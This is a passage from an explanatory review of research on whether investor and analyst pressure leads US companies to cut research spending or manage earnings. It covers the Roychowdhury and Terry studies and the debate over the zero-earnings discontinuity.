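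The draft partly avoided this problem by treating joining the index as an outside event that shortens the time institutions hold a company's shares, and estimating how research spending responded. Research spending fell and earnings rose. When Cremers and colleagues repeated the analysis with companies ranked between 2,900th and 3,100th that never joined the index, the effects disappeared, so being about that size is not enough to produce them.

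The number of analysts following a firm also rose, from about four to six, when it joined the index. More analysts might mean more pressure to meet forecasts, even if the shareholders stayed the same. In the published study, however, the fall in research remained when Cremers and colleagues controlled for the number of analysts and for ownership by passive funds.

The two versions also differ on how long the effects last. In the draft, the short-term investors left over a period of about three years and research spending recovered, whereas in the published article the transient investors stayed and research spending did not recover. The difference may come from how short-term ownership was measured. The draft mainly used how long institutions had held each company's shares, and the published article used Bushee's transient category. The duration affects how much harm one should infer, because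 losing a year's funding harms a laboratory much less than losing it permanently.

### Evidence that institutions help innovation

A company can spend less on research and still invent as much if the research it cuts was not very productive. Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013), in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, therefore counted the patents of 803 US companies between 1991 and 1999, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited often. An extra 10 percentage points of institutional ownership was associated with about 7% more citation-weighted patents, or 188 instead of 176 for the average company. Companies with more institutional ownership spent only slightly more on research, so most of the difference came from more successful research rather than higher spending.

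Institutions might simply pick innovative companies. To address this possibility, Aghion and colleagues looked at companies that joined the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Investors compare fund managers' results with the index, so managers have reason to buy shares in these companies whatever they think of their research. Institutional ownership rose after companies joined, and this increase was also associated with more innovation.

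Aghion and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that managers prefer a quiet life and institutions make them work harder. The other is that managers want to innovate but fear losing their jobs if a good project fails through bad luck, and well-informed owners reduce that risk because they can tell bad luck from bad management.

If managers are lazy, institutions should matter less in competitive industries, because competition already keeps managers working. If managers are afraid, institutions should matter more there, because competition makes managers' positions more precarious. Institutions turned out to matter more. Companies with high institutional ownership were also less likely to dismiss the chief executive when profit fell. Degeorge and colleagues' explanation of why thresholds matter relies on boards dismissing executives who miss them, so owners who understand the reason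 for a bad year could weaken the temptation to cut research.

In Aghion and colleagues' 2008 draft, the results for different kinds of institution are harder to reconcile with Bushee's. Dedicated and transient institutions had an equally positive association with innovation, while quasi-indexers had none.

The two sets of findings can both be true. Bushee studied companies with a small earnings decline to reverse and found harm only where transient ownership was very high, while Aghion and colleagues averaged over good and bad years. A company might gain from transient owners in most years and still cut research when it is close to a target. The sample used by Aghion and colleagues also consists of large companies with at least one cited patent. Half of the observations had seven or fewer citation-weighted patents, while the average was 176, so a minority of companies accounts for most of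 the citation-weighted patents. The companies that join the Russell 2000 from below are much smaller than those in this sample.

### How selling can reward long-term investment

Edmans (2009), in *Blockholder Trading, Market Efficiency, and Managerial Myopia*, gave a theoretical reason why active trading might make managers more patient. Suppose a company reports a disappointing profit because it is investing heavily in a good drug. Most investors see only the profit and can't tell whether the business is failing. A large shareholder who has studied the drug keeps his shares, which supports the price. If the company had instead kept its profit high by cutting good research, he would have sold and the price would have dropped. Because the price reflects the quality of the investment as well as the latest earnings, the manager has less to fear from investing.

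This argument depends on shareholders being free to sell, because one who could never sell would gain little from finding out that the research was going badly. Shareholders also need a large stake, since an investor with more shares avoids a larger loss by selling early.

That second condition limits how far Edmans's theory applies to the transient institutions Bushee worried about. They trade freely, but by definition they hold small stakes. Numeric Investors, for example, owned 0.4% of the average company in its portfolio and had no stake above 5%. The theory fits a patient investor who holds a large stake and is willing to sell it, and such an investor would probably count as dedicated in Bushee's classification.

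In *Do Transient Institutional Investors Really Impede Innovation?*, Jiang, John, Wang and colleagues (2023) found the usual pattern, that companies with more transient ownership produced fewer patents and fewer citations. But they suspected that some unmeasured feature of these companies was responsible, so they looked at times when events in other industries distracted a company's transient owners. If an institution holds shares in both oil and software companies, a dramatic event in the oil industry will draw its attention away from software, but shouldn't otherwise affect the software company's research.

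Jiang and colleagues found that innovation fell when a company's transient investors were distracted, and that it fell more when few analysts were watching the company in their place. They conclude that transient investors encourage innovation by monitoring managers.

The distraction result is useful evidence about attention, but it doesn't show what would happen if a company had fewer transient owners. A company might do better with attentive transient owners than with distracted ones, and better still with dedicated owners. Distraction could even work through the mechanism in Stein's model. An investor with no time to study a company may rely more on its headline profit, which would give the manager a stronger reason to inflate it. If so, the study fits well with Borochin and Yang's finding about thinly spread holdings.

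Investors can also put pressure on managers by supporting a takeover. Columbia Business School's *Myopic Management* (2020) describes a study by Daniel Keum, who revisited two earlier papers that had defended the stock market's influence on innovation. Keum studied more than 4,000 public companies between 1976 and 2000, when some US states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Companies protected by these laws produced 2.8% more patents, and those patents received 5.2% more citations. The effects of outside pressure depended on how much of the company institutions owned and how competitive its market was, which Keum thinks explains some of the disagreement between earlier studies. His results concern managers who fear losing the company, so the results don't show that a small earnings decline has the same effect.

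### Research cuts after a wave of selling

*The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) raises the further possibility that some managers cut research to prove that their company is healthy. The study uses a scandal that began in September 2003, when US regulators accused several mutual fund families of letting favoured clients trade on unfair terms. Customers withdrew their money, and the funds had to sell shares in companies that had nothing to do with the scandal, which put pressure on those companies' share prices.

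Aghamolla and colleagues counted how often a company cut research and also matched the analysts' forecast or beat it by no more than three cents a share. This happened in 11.2% of cases on average between 2000 and 2006, and was 16.4 percentage points more likely when the funds in the scandal held one standard deviation more of the company's shares. The effect is larger than the average itself, which is a reason for some caution about the exact number. The researchers found no sign that these companies also used accounting estimates to raise profit.

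Their explanation is that managers at sound companies knew the price fall was temporary but could not convince investors by saying so. Reporting a good profit was more persuasive, because a company with lasting damage would have had to sacrifice more to report the same number. The finance chiefs Graham and colleagues interviewed likewise doubted that a company could explain away a missed earnings target.

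The explanation has some support. Companies that beat the forecast by a wide margin showed no such link with research cuts, presumably because their profits were convincing without cuts. Investors also responded more favourably to earnings announcements from companies that had cut research to reach the forecast, but only where the funds in the scandal held a lot of the shares.

The study doesn't rule out the older concern about short-term investors. In 2004 the SEC made mutual funds disclose their holdings every quarter instead of every six months, which gave some fund managers a reason to care more about quick results. Companies these funds invested in were more likely to meet forecasts by cutting research, and the scandal had a stronger effect on those companies.

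The companies that cut research after the scandal earned higher share returns over the next three years than a group of similar companies. But Aghamolla and colleagues chose that group to represent companies whose troubles were more likely to last, so healthier companies should have done better whether or not they cut research. Even in their model, the cuts are wasteful because the company invests less than it would if investors could see how sound it was.

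## Low spending at firms that narrowly avoid a loss

Bushee, like García Osma and Young, studied companies that could hide a shortfall by cutting research. Other researchers have chosen companies by the profit they reported. Small profits are much more common than small losses, so economists have asked whether some companies reach a small profit by spending unusually little.

### The missing small losses

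Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) divided US companies' annual profits by their market values and sorted the results into narrow intervals. They found unusually few companies just below zero and unusually many just above. In *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) report that the pattern was weaker among companies with a poor recent record. Those companies may gain less from a small profit because lenders and suppliers are already worried about them.

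Degeorge and colleagues found bunching at all three earnings targets in the quarterly results of 5,387 companies between 1974 and 1996. The number of companies jumped at the point where earnings per share exactly matched those of a year earlier, as if some companies had turned small declines into no change. There was no obvious reason to expect a jump there, since the most common change was a rise of three cents. Of the three targets, reporting a profit seemed to matter most.

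Degeorge and colleagues also noticed that dividing earnings by the share price, which researchers often do to make large and small companies comparable, creates a false cluster at zero. Companies round earnings per share to the nearest cent, so many report exactly zero. A zero stays at zero after the division, but one-cent profits spread out, because one cent is 0.1% of a $10 share and 0.02% of a $50 share. Degeorge and colleagues left earnings in cents and dropped the companies with the highest and lowest share prices, and they still found bunching.

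Durtschi and Easton argued in *Earnings Management?* (2005), and in a 2009 article with the same main title, that researchers' own methods had produced the whole pattern. One reason they gave is that investors value loss-making companies differently. Suppose one company earns a cent a share and its shares cost $10, while another loses a cent and its shares cost $2. Dividing by price puts the profit at 0.1% and the loss at −0.5%. This moves the loss farther from zero than the profit and helps to reduce the number of companies just below zero, even though neither manager changed the reported earnings. The choice of sample can have a similar effect if a database leaves out more companies with small losses than with small profits. When Durtschi and Easton plotted earnings in plain dollars, in intervals of $100,000, the break at zero disappeared.

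Burgstahler and Chuk replied that $100,000 is the wrong interval for most companies. They divided companies into four groups by market value. The median company was worth $7.5 million in the smallest group and almost $2 billion in the largest. Managers of a company worth $7.5 million would struggle to find $100,000, so most small companies in the interval just below zero could not have escaped it. Managers of a company worth $2 billion could close a gap many times that size. Small companies also made up most of the observations near zero in Durtschi and Easton's plot. When Burgstahler and Chuk used wider intervals for larger companies, from $20,000 to $2.5 million, the break reappeared in the three larger groups. The evidence from the smallest group was inconclusive because its most common result was a tiny profit anyway.

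Burgstahler and Chuk set their intervals at roughly the fraction of market value that earlier studies had used, which makes it less likely that they chose them to suit their argument. They also found more companies than expected reporting earnings per share at multiples of ten cents, especially at exactly $1.00. Investors' treatment of losses seems unlikely to explain that pattern.

Degiannakis et al. (2023) list taxes among the other innocent explanations, since tax shrinks a profit towards zero. But *Evidence that financing decisions contribute to the zero-earnings discontinuity* reports a break at zero in earnings before tax as well. It finds none in earnings before interest, which suggests that borrowing decisions contribute to the break. Those decisions needn't be innocent, because a manager could borrow less to report a profit.

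The break in annual profits disappeared soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened oversight of company accounts, as Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015) showed in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*. This is hard for Durtschi and Easton to explain, because researchers kept dividing by price and choosing samples as before. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) found that the break persisted in quarterly profits, which don't have to be audited.

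Managers' efforts to avoid losses therefore seem the best explanation for at least part of the bunching. But a histogram of profits can't show which companies' managers made these efforts, or whether they did so by cutting research, delaying repairs or lowering a bad-debt estimate.

### Predicting what a firm would normally spend

*Earnings management through real activities manipulation* (Roychowdhury, 2006) examined how companies avoid reporting a loss. An earlier study by Dechow, Richardson and Tuna did not find that companies with small profits made unusual use of accruals, so Roychowdhury looked at their spending and production.

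He counted research, advertising, and selling, general and administrative expenses as discretionary spending. The last of these is a broad line in company accounts. It often includes staff training, maintenance and travel, but it also covers costs such as head-office salaries that are harder to cut quickly. To estimate what a company would normally spend, he used this regression:

DISEXP(t) / A(t−1) = α₀ + α₁ × [1 / A(t−1)] + β × [S(t−1) / A(t−1)] + ε(t)

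DISEXP(t) is discretionary spending this year, A(t−1) is total assets at the end of last year, and S(t−1) is last year's sales. Dividing by assets makes companies of different sizes comparable. The residual, ε(t), is what the company spent minus what the regression predicts, and Roychowdhury calls this abnormal discretionary spending. A negative residual means the company spent less than predicted.

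He used last year's sales because managers may also inflate this year's, for example with a December discount. If the prediction were based on this year's sales, the discount would raise predicted spending, and the company would appear to have cut its spending when it had only sold more.

Roychowdhury estimated the regression separately for each industry in each year, which gave him 416 sets of coefficients. On average, α₀ was 0.152, α₁ was 2.75 (with assets in millions of dollars) and β was 0.160. Suppose a company ended last year with assets of $200 million after sales of $250 million. Using the average coefficients, its normal spending as a share of assets is

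0.152 + 2.75/200 + 0.160 × (250/200) = 0.366,

or about $73 million. If it actually spent $65 million, its abnormal spending is about −$8 million, or −4% of assets.

A single residual means little, because the regression explains only 38% of the variation in discretionary spending on average, and companies differ for many reasons unrelated to earnings targets. The method therefore relies on comparing averages across groups of companies. If companies with small profits have lower average residuals than others, pressure to avoid a loss is one possible reason.

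### Spending and production at firms with small profits

The full sample had 21,758 annual results from 4,252 US companies between 1987 and 2001, excluding banks and regulated industries. Roychowdhury labelled a company "suspect" in any year when its profit was at least zero but less than 0.5% of its assets at the start of the year. For the company in the example, that means a profit of less than $1 million. This definition covered 503 of the annual results.

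He ran a second regression to compare the residuals of suspect companies with those of other companies, allowing for size, profit, and market-to-book ratio (a rough guide to growth prospects). He did the same for production costs and cash flow from operations.

Production costs are the cost of goods sold plus any increase in inventory. He included them because a manufacturer can raise profit by making more than it can sell. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million and makes a million units, so each unit carries $10 of fixed cost. If it makes 1.25 million units, each carries only $8. The company still sells a million units, but it now subtracts $8 million of fixed cost from profit instead of $10 million. The other $2 million is counted as inventory until the company sells the extra units. Profit rises, even though the company has spent more cash to make goods it hasn't sold.

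The table gives the average difference between suspect companies and others, as a percentage of assets.

| | Small profit, compared with all other firms | Small profit, compared with firms whose profit or loss was within 7.5% of assets | One cent above analysts' forecast, compared with other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary spending | −5.9 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| Production costs | +5.0 | +2.8 | +0.8 |
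| Cash flow from operations | −2.0 | −1.7 | −0.7 |

The first column shows the result Roychowdhury's method is best known for. A gap of 5.9% of assets is large when the median company's discretionary spending is 37% of assets. But that column compares companies that barely broke even with very profitable companies and heavy loss-makers. The middle column is a fairer comparison because it leaves out these extremes, and its spending gap is more than two-thirds smaller.

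Companies that narrowly avoided a loss also had less cash flow than expected. Cutting spending should leave a company with more cash, whereas discounts and overproduction leave it with less, so spending cuts can't be the whole explanation.

The results for analysts' forecasts are weaker. The last column uses the consensus just before the earnings announcement, which managers can't know when they set their budgets. When Roychowdhury used the consensus at the end of the year, the results were barely significant even at the 10% level.

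His evidence on research is also weaker than his main result. When he ran the test on research spending alone, suspect companies spent 0.8% of assets less than expected, which fell just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Most of the 5.9% gap must therefore have come from advertising and administrative costs. Some of that could be lower spending on training or maintenance, which are also hidden investment, but some could be lower spending on ordinary expenses such as travel.

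Roychowdhury considered whether suspect companies were responding sensibly to hard times. He divided companies with profits or losses near zero into 30 narrow intervals. Production costs were much higher in the interval just above zero than in any other, including those with worse results. Hard times seem unlikely to affect companies earning 0.3% of assets but spare those losing 2%.

The pattern is less clear for discretionary spending, which was also significantly low at companies that lost between 0.5% and 1% of assets and at those that lost between 2.5% and 3%. Some of these companies may have cut spending to avoid a loss and failed, but ordinary cost-cutting would also produce low spending.

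Roychowdhury also found that low spending and high production costs were less pronounced at suspect companies with more institutional owners, which fits Bushee's finding for institutions as a whole. He argues that if the low spending were good management, sophisticated investors would have no reason to restrain it. That is reasonable, though institutions may also prefer companies that have less need to cut.

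### What happens when regulators police the accounts harder

Executives told Graham and colleagues that they would rather change real business decisions than accounting estimates. Stricter accounting rules might therefore push them to change real decisions more often. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) compared US companies before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and found that afterward they managed earnings less through accruals and more through real decisions.

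Amy Zang (2012) studied how managers choose between real actions and accruals. A summary from her university, HKUST, describes a sample of 6,680 annual results between 1987 and 2008 from companies that had just met or beaten one of the three earnings targets. Companies relied more on real actions when regulators were watching accounts closely, or when the companies had used up much of their accounting flexibility in earlier years. They relied more on accruals when real actions would have hurt them more, for instance because they were in poor financial health or had a weak position in their industry.

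A company has to cut research before the year ends, but it can still adjust accruals through its accounting estimates afterwards, when it knows how far it is from the target. Zang found that companies used accruals less when real actions, such as research cuts, had raised profit more than expected, and more when those actions had raised it too little.

Part of that trade-off could come from how she chose the sample. All of these companies ended up at a target, so those that cut spending more would have needed less help from accruals, even if no manager deliberately balanced the two. The choice of sample doesn't explain why companies shifted towards real actions when regulators became stricter, which is the more important result for research budgets. Making it harder to adjust the accounts may protect investors from misleading profits but also encourage companies to cancel useful work.

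But after 2002, companies' annual profits stopped bunching just above zero, and the bunching should have continued if real actions had fully replaced accruals. The most likely explanation is that real actions are imprecise. A manager who cuts the budget in October doesn't know the final profit, so the company may finish well above zero or slightly below it. Makarem, Hussainey and Zalata (2018) provide some support in *Earnings management in the aftermath of the zero-earnings discontinuity disappearance*, which found that companies with small losses and companies with small profits both used accruals and real actions to raise earnings between 2002 and 2011. If that is right, researchers who compare the two groups will underestimate how much cutting takes place, because both groups cut.

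### Problems with measuring abnormal spending

Roychowdhury's residual includes everything that affects spending apart from industry, year, size and last year's sales, including business strategy. A discount retailer spends little on advertising and head-office staff and most of its revenue on the goods it sells, while a luxury retailer does the opposite. The discounter will therefore have abnormally low discretionary spending and abnormally high production costs every year, which is the combination Roychowdhury treats as a sign of manipulation. Across his whole sample, the two measures have a correlation of −63%. He suggests that managers use both kinds of manipulation at once to raise earnings, but differences in strategy would produce the same correlation.

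Weaker growth prospects may also explain the low spending. Investors expected less growth from the suspect companies, whose market-to-book ratio averaged 1.6, compared with 2.75 at the rest. A company with few promising products has good reason to spend less on research and marketing.

Roychowdhury replies that his second regression controls for growth prospects, size and profit. He also matched each company with another in its industry that had earned a similar return on assets in the previous year, and a gap of 4.6% of assets remained. Matching accounts for recent performance fairly well but does less to account for strategy, since a discounter and a luxury shop can earn the same return. Comparing each company with its own past spending would be better. The spike in production costs just above zero profit is the best evidence that strategy isn't the whole explanation, because there is no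 reason for discounters to be concentrated there.

Using two regressions also introduces an error. If suspect companies have lower sales than others, the first regression will attribute some of their low spending to low sales, and the second will underestimate the spending gap. When the second regression includes several variables that are related to sales and to one another, the error can go in either direction. Including all the variables in a single regression avoids the problem. The error in Roychowdhury's main result may be modest, since sales were 1.39 times assets at suspect companies and 1.48 times at others, but later researchers have used his residuals to study many other things that could be more closely tied to sales.

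#### Are the amounts believable?

Ball (2013), in *Accounting informs investors and earnings management is rife*, criticized the whole literature. He called the belief that earnings management is rife one of the "most incorrect" in accounting research, according to Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*. Ball argued that the estimated amounts are implausibly large, and he doubted that academics with public data could detect distortions missed by auditors, who see far more and have strong reasons to look.

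The argument about auditors is weaker against real management, which auditors don't have to approve. The argument about amounts is more serious. For the company with $200 million of assets, a gap of 5.9% is almost $12 million a year, but its reported profit is less than $1 million. Without the supposed cut, it would have made a pre-tax loss of more than $10 million. Degeorge and colleagues' model implies that a manager that far below the target should give up on reaching it.

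The fairer comparison, with a gap of 1.8% of assets, implies a more believable cut of about $3.6 million. But this is an average over all suspect companies, and many must have earned a small profit without trying to. If half of them did, the other half would have had to cut 3.6% of assets, or about a tenth of a typical company's discretionary spending. That is possible, but a lot to cut in a year without anyone noticing.

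Gerakos and colleagues partly answer Ball. A company may use both real actions and accruals, so a total that looks too large can consist of two reasonable parts. In one of their examples, adjustments with a standard deviation of about 1.5% of assets divide into 0.9% from real actions and 0.6% from accruals. This doesn't explain Roychowdhury's 5.9%, which is for discretionary spending alone.

#### Research under another name

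Researchers can also mistake a change in how a company classifies its costs for a change in its research. If a company moves $5 million of engineers' pay from its research line to administrative expenses, its reported research falls by that amount but the research itself doesn't change. Roychowdhury's broad measure avoids this error because it adds the two lines together. It doesn't avoid the error if the company moves the pay to the cost of goods sold, because discretionary spending would then fall and production costs would rise, again matching what he treats as signs of manipulation. But moving a cost between expense lines leaves profit unchanged, so it wouldn't help a company avoid a loss.

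When a software company starts to capitalise its development costs, its reported research expense falls and its profit rises, even though its programmers carry on as before. This accounting change looks like a research cut, but it probably isn't the main explanation for Roychowdhury's results. Companies usually report capitalised development costs as investment, which would raise their operating cash flow, and his suspect companies had unusually low operating cash flow.

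Companies that report no research figure may do no research, or they may include it in another line. Roychowdhury treated a missing figure as zero whenever the company reported its selling, general and administrative expenses. This does little harm to his broad measure, which still counts research included in those expenses. In his test of research alone, however, some companies that do research appear to do none. The error is worse in studies of year-to-year changes, because a company that stops disclosing its research will appear to have cut it to zero. Researchers can instead drop companies with missing figures, but they then lose some of the companies whose research is best hidden from investors.

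### Using later profits to tell the two methods apart

Gerakos and colleagues avoid estimating normal spending. They start from the fact that managed earnings have to reverse, and argue that real and accrual management reverse in different ways. In their example, a company normally has sales of $100, expenses of $60 and a profit of $40. One year its sales drop to $90, but its managers still want to report a $40 profit.

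If managers understate bad debts by $10, expenses appear to be $50 and profit is $40. The next year, when the customers fail to pay, expenses rise to $70 and profit falls to $30. Total profit over the two years is the same as if they had done nothing. If managers cut $10 of advertising instead, profit is again $40, but the company attracts fewer customers, so next year's sales fall by $15 and profit is only $25. Accrual management should therefore reduce the part of later profit that comes from accounting entries, while real management should reduce the part that comes from cash.

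For their annual test, Gerakos and colleagues chose companies whose profit had risen slightly although their sales had not grown. They compared 3,268 of these results with 19,597 from companies with similarly small rises in profit but growing sales. High profits were less likely to last at the companies without sales growth. For each extra dollar of profit in one year, the change in profit the next year was about 14 cents lower at these companies than at the others. Roughly eight cents of that difference came from cash and six from accruals, which suggests that companies used both to raise profit.

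The September 2025 draft gives inconsistent figures for the shares of earnings management done through real actions and through accruals. The introduction puts real actions at 35% and accruals at 65%. The results section puts them at 70% and 30%, and the best-fitting version of the model puts real actions at 55%. In the detailed results, the model matches the suspect companies when accruals make up a third of the adjustment but not when they make up two-thirds. The introduction therefore probably has the two shares reversed, and real actions account for more than half.

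Whichever of these figures is used, the comparison is limited because companies without sales growth differ from growing ones in many other ways. A rise in profit without a rise in sales may be less likely to last even if nobody has manipulated it. For example, a one-off fall in the price of materials would raise cash profits this year but not the next.

The quarterly results are clearer. Gerakos and colleagues compared 8,902 fourth quarters in which companies met the analysts' forecast or beat it by a cent with 5,246 in which they missed it by one or two cents. Profits were again less persistent at the companies that reached the forecast, but the whole difference came from accruals. In the best-fitting version of the model, accounting makes up 99.9% of the earnings management. They argue that managers have little time to change a company's operations in the last few weeks of a quarter but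 can still revise accounting estimates.

This is hard to reconcile with the finance chiefs who told Graham and colleagues that they would cut discretionary spending before adjusting the accounts. It is good evidence against large last-minute cuts in spending that affects sales quickly, such as advertising. It is weaker evidence against cuts in research, because the test relies on a real cut reducing sales in the next quarter, and a cancelled research project may not affect sales for years. The only immediate sign would be that cash spending returned to normal, an effect about half as large as the model predicts. The comparison would also miss cuts that both groups made earlier in the year, before they knew whether they would reach the forecast.

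## Research growth at firms that just meet or just miss analysts' forecasts

Terry looked at research spending directly rather than inferring cuts from later profits. He compared US companies that just met analysts' forecasts with those that just missed them, then built a model to estimate how much the pressure to meet forecasts harms the economy.

### Measuring the jump at the forecast

Terry combined analysts' forecasts with company accounts from 1990 to 2018 for a sample of 10,664 annual results from about 1,500 companies. Most of the companies are large, and the companies together accounted for about half of US research and development spending in 2018. Terry's *Supplement to "The Macro Impact of Short-Termism"* (2023) reports a median research budget of $56 million and a median profit of $96 million.

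Terry measured how far each company's profit was from its target using the forecast error, which is reported profit minus the median forecast, divided by the company's assets. If analysts expect $100 million from a company with $2 billion in assets and it reports $101 million, its forecast error is 0.05%. Reported profit here means "Street" earnings, the version analysts follow, which gives companies more discretion than the official accounting measure. Terry used forecasts from around the start of the fiscal year, when managers still have time to change the research budget.

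He then estimated this regression, giving more weight to companies closer to the forecast:

X(j,t) = α + β × fe(j,t) + γ × fe(j,t) × I(j,t) + δ × I(j,t) + ε(j,t)

X(j,t) is the outcome for company j in year t, such as the growth of its research spending, and fe(j,t) is its forecast error. I(j,t) equals one if the company met or beat the forecast and zero if it missed. The regression fits a line with slope β to the companies that missed and a line with slope β + γ to those that met or beat the forecast. The first line has a height of α at a forecast error of zero and the second has a height of α + δ, so δ is the jump in the outcome at that point. ε(j,t) covers everything else that affects the outcome.

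The two slopes matter because cutting research raises profit at any company, whether or not it is near a target. Companies that spend less on research than analysts expected therefore tend to have higher forecast errors. This explains a sloping line, but not a sudden drop in research growth exactly at the forecast.

For most outcomes, Terry subtracted each company's average and then the average for the year, so a company that always expands its research slowly doesn't count as having cut it. This avoids much of the problem in Roychowdhury's study, where a discount retailer's permanently low spending looked like manipulation.

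### What differs between the two groups

The table gives Terry's estimates of δ, the outcome at companies that just met the forecast minus the outcome at those that just missed. An estimate about twice as large as its standard error is significant at the usual 5% level.

| Outcome | Difference (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | −4.44 | 1.55 |
| Growth in selling, general and administrative spending | −3.51 | 1.01 |
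| Change in capital investment rate | −2.00 | 1.53 |
| Growth in number of patents over four years | −23.0 | 7.16 |
| Change in market value of patents, relative to assets | −5.61 | 3.36 |
| Change in citation-weighted patents, relative to assets | −1.15 | 0.61 |
| Total pay of chief executives and finance chiefs | +3.63 | 1.67 |
| Chance that these executives leave the next year | −2.83 | 0.84 |

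Research grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at the companies that just met the forecast, though it may still have been growing. Overhead spending grew 3.5 percentage points more slowly. The two results partly overlap, because many companies include research in their overhead figures.

The difference in capital investment could easily be chance, though its standard error is too large to rule out a real cut. The gap is only about 5% of the standard deviation of capital investment, compared with 17% for research. One would expect this smaller gap if managers were trying to raise this year's profit, because cancelling a machine saves little depreciation in the first year.

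Terry used patents to check that the research cuts were real, because a company can't improve its patent record by recording research costs under another heading. Patenting grew more slowly at the companies that just met the forecast, but the 23-point gap is the largest of several estimates. The supplement gives gaps of 8.8 points after one year, 10.8 after two and 6.9 after three, the last not statistically significant. The first-year gap is also suspiciously early, because patent offices often take years to grant a patent, so most patents granted the next year must come from research that began before the cut. Some companies that just met the forecast may already have been running out of ideas.

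Executives had reason to care about meeting the forecast. Chief executives and finance chiefs earned 3.6% more in total when their company just met it, and they were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave the next year. The average departure rate was 12.3%, but this includes retirements and probably executives whose company was taken over, so it isn't a rate of dismissal.

For pay and departures, Terry used forecasts issued within about three months of the earnings announcement instead of those from the start of the year, so these results concern somewhat different companies from the research results. A company that cuts research in the spring to meet January's forecast can still miss December's, which is the one used for the pay results.

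### Why the gap is not the effect of meeting a forecast

Because managers can influence which side of the forecast their company lands on, Terry uses the jump in research growth only to detect manipulation.

The gap doesn't measure the size of the cuts either, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 200 companies plan the same growth in research and are heading for profits close to the forecast, half slightly above it and half slightly below. Then 28 of the companies below the forecast cut their research growth by 20 percentage points and reach it. As a result, 128 companies just meet the forecast and 72 just miss it, a ratio of about 1.8, the same ratio Terry found among companies within about 10% of the forecast. Average research growth is 4.4 points lower among the companies that just meet the forecast than among those that just miss it. But the 28 companies cut their research growth by 20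 points, and the average cut across all 200 is only 2.8 points.

In Terry's model, companies with stronger businesses have larger research budgets, so they can free up a given amount of money with a proportionately smaller cut. More of them just meet the forecast as a result. They also tend to have higher revenue and profit in later years, which makes any damage from the cuts harder to see.

The comparison also misses research cuts that both groups make. When Terry made profits less predictable for the managers in his model, the gap in research growth between the two groups shrank, but the loss to the economy grew because more companies trimmed research as a precaution. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that pressure to meet forecasts does little harm.

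Companies may also meet a forecast by persuading analysts to lower it. *Living up to Analyst Expectations* (Shore, 2023) avoided this problem by studying forecast changes that managers didn't cause. When two brokers merge, they often dismiss analysts who cover the same companies. If the departing analysts are habitually optimistic, the consensus forecast drops for reasons unrelated to the company's business. Shore used 27 of these mergers between 1990 and 2020.

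He found that earnings moved almost one for one with the forecasts when he measured both in standard deviations. But the whole response came from accruals, and the evidence that companies adjusted research spending was mixed. Earnings also responded as much to lower forecasts as to higher ones. If managers feared only falling short, a lower forecast should have given them little reason to report lower earnings.

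Shore's results seriously challenge the idea that research is the main thing managers adjust. They may not contradict Terry's, because Shore used the last consensus before the fiscal year ended, when managers have little time left to change a research programme. Gerakos and colleagues likewise found signs of real earnings management over a full year but not in a single quarter. Shore's one-for-one response is also surprisingly large, since it implies that managers can change reported profit by nearly as much as analysts' moods change their forecasts.

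### How punishing a miss can raise a company's value

Boards could promise managers that missing analysts' forecasts won't affect their pay. Terry suggests that boards instead cut pay when profit falls below the forecast to keep managers, who in his model enjoy research for its own sake, from overspending on it.

In the simplest version of the model, the manager keeps adding research until

1 − φ + θf = B.

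B is the present value of the profit from one more dollar of research, which declines as the company takes on less promising projects. The dollar costs 1, and φ is the value the manager places on his private enjoyment of spending it. θ is the penalty for missing the forecast, and f is how much another dollar of research raises the chance of a miss.

Shareholders want research to continue until B falls to 1, when the last dollar just pays for itself. Without a penalty, the manager continues until B is 1 − φ. If φ is 0.09, he will accept projects that return as little as 91 cents on the dollar. But if the board chooses a penalty that makes θf equal to φ, the two cancel out and he chooses the amount shareholders want. Analysts know about the penalty and forecast profit correctly on average. But profit also depends on luck, so every extra dollar of research still makes a miss more likely.

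In the full model, managers know more than analysts about how lucky the year has been. A manager who sees that profit will land slightly below the forecast cuts research to close the gap, however good the research is. The penalty restrains overspending in general but also causes wasteful cuts at companies close to their targets, so boards choose a milder penalty than in the simple version.

Terry chose the model's parameters to match 12 statistics from real companies between 2003 and 2018, including the bunching of profits just above forecasts. Terry estimates that managers who faced no penalty for missing forecasts would treat a dollar of research as if it cost about 91 cents. The penalties boards choose raise this to about 93 cents. If boards dropped these penalties, the average company would lose 1.25% of its value, or $34 million at the median company.

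### Why the economy can lose when companies gain

Research also benefits people who don't own shares in the company. Other companies build on its discoveries, and customers may get more value from a new product than they pay for it. Shareholders ignore these benefits, so the research budget that is best for them is too small for society as a whole. A manager who overspends on research out of vanity partly makes up for this shortfall, so a board that restrains the manager increases it.

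In Terry's model, raising the manager's perceived cost of research from 91 to 93 cents lowers research spending by about 4.5%. Each 1% fall in research reduces innovation by about 0.42%, so innovation falls by about 1.9%. All growth in the model comes from innovation, and the economy grows at 2% a year, so growth should fall by about 0.04 percentage points. Terry's full calculation gives 0.047 points. After five years, output would be about 0.25% lower than without the pressure. He estimates that the welfare loss is equivalent to about 1.1% of consumption.

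Shareholders' gain from the penalties may come mostly from lower interest rates rather than better research decisions. In the model, faster growth leads people to save less because they expect to be richer later, which raises interest rates and makes future profits worth less today. If all boards dropped their penalties, growth would rise by 0.047 percentage points and the interest rate by about 0.1 points. That alone would lower company values by roughly 1.2%, nearly all of the 1.25% loss. Terry's description of how he solved the model suggests that the 1.25% figure includes this effect. If it does, a single company that stopped punishing its managers would lose much less.

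### Which assumptions produce these results

The claim that short-term pressure disciplines managers is largely built into Terry's model. He assumes that boards choose the penalties that maximise company value, and he doesn't observe managers wasting money on research. Under his assumption, if managers had no wish to overspend, boards would set no penalties and profits would not bunch at the forecast. Real profits do bunch, so the model implies that managers want to overspend. But if the pressure comes from investors, as in Stein's theory, profits would bunch even at companies whose managers had no such wish. Terry accepts that some of the pressure probably does come from investors.

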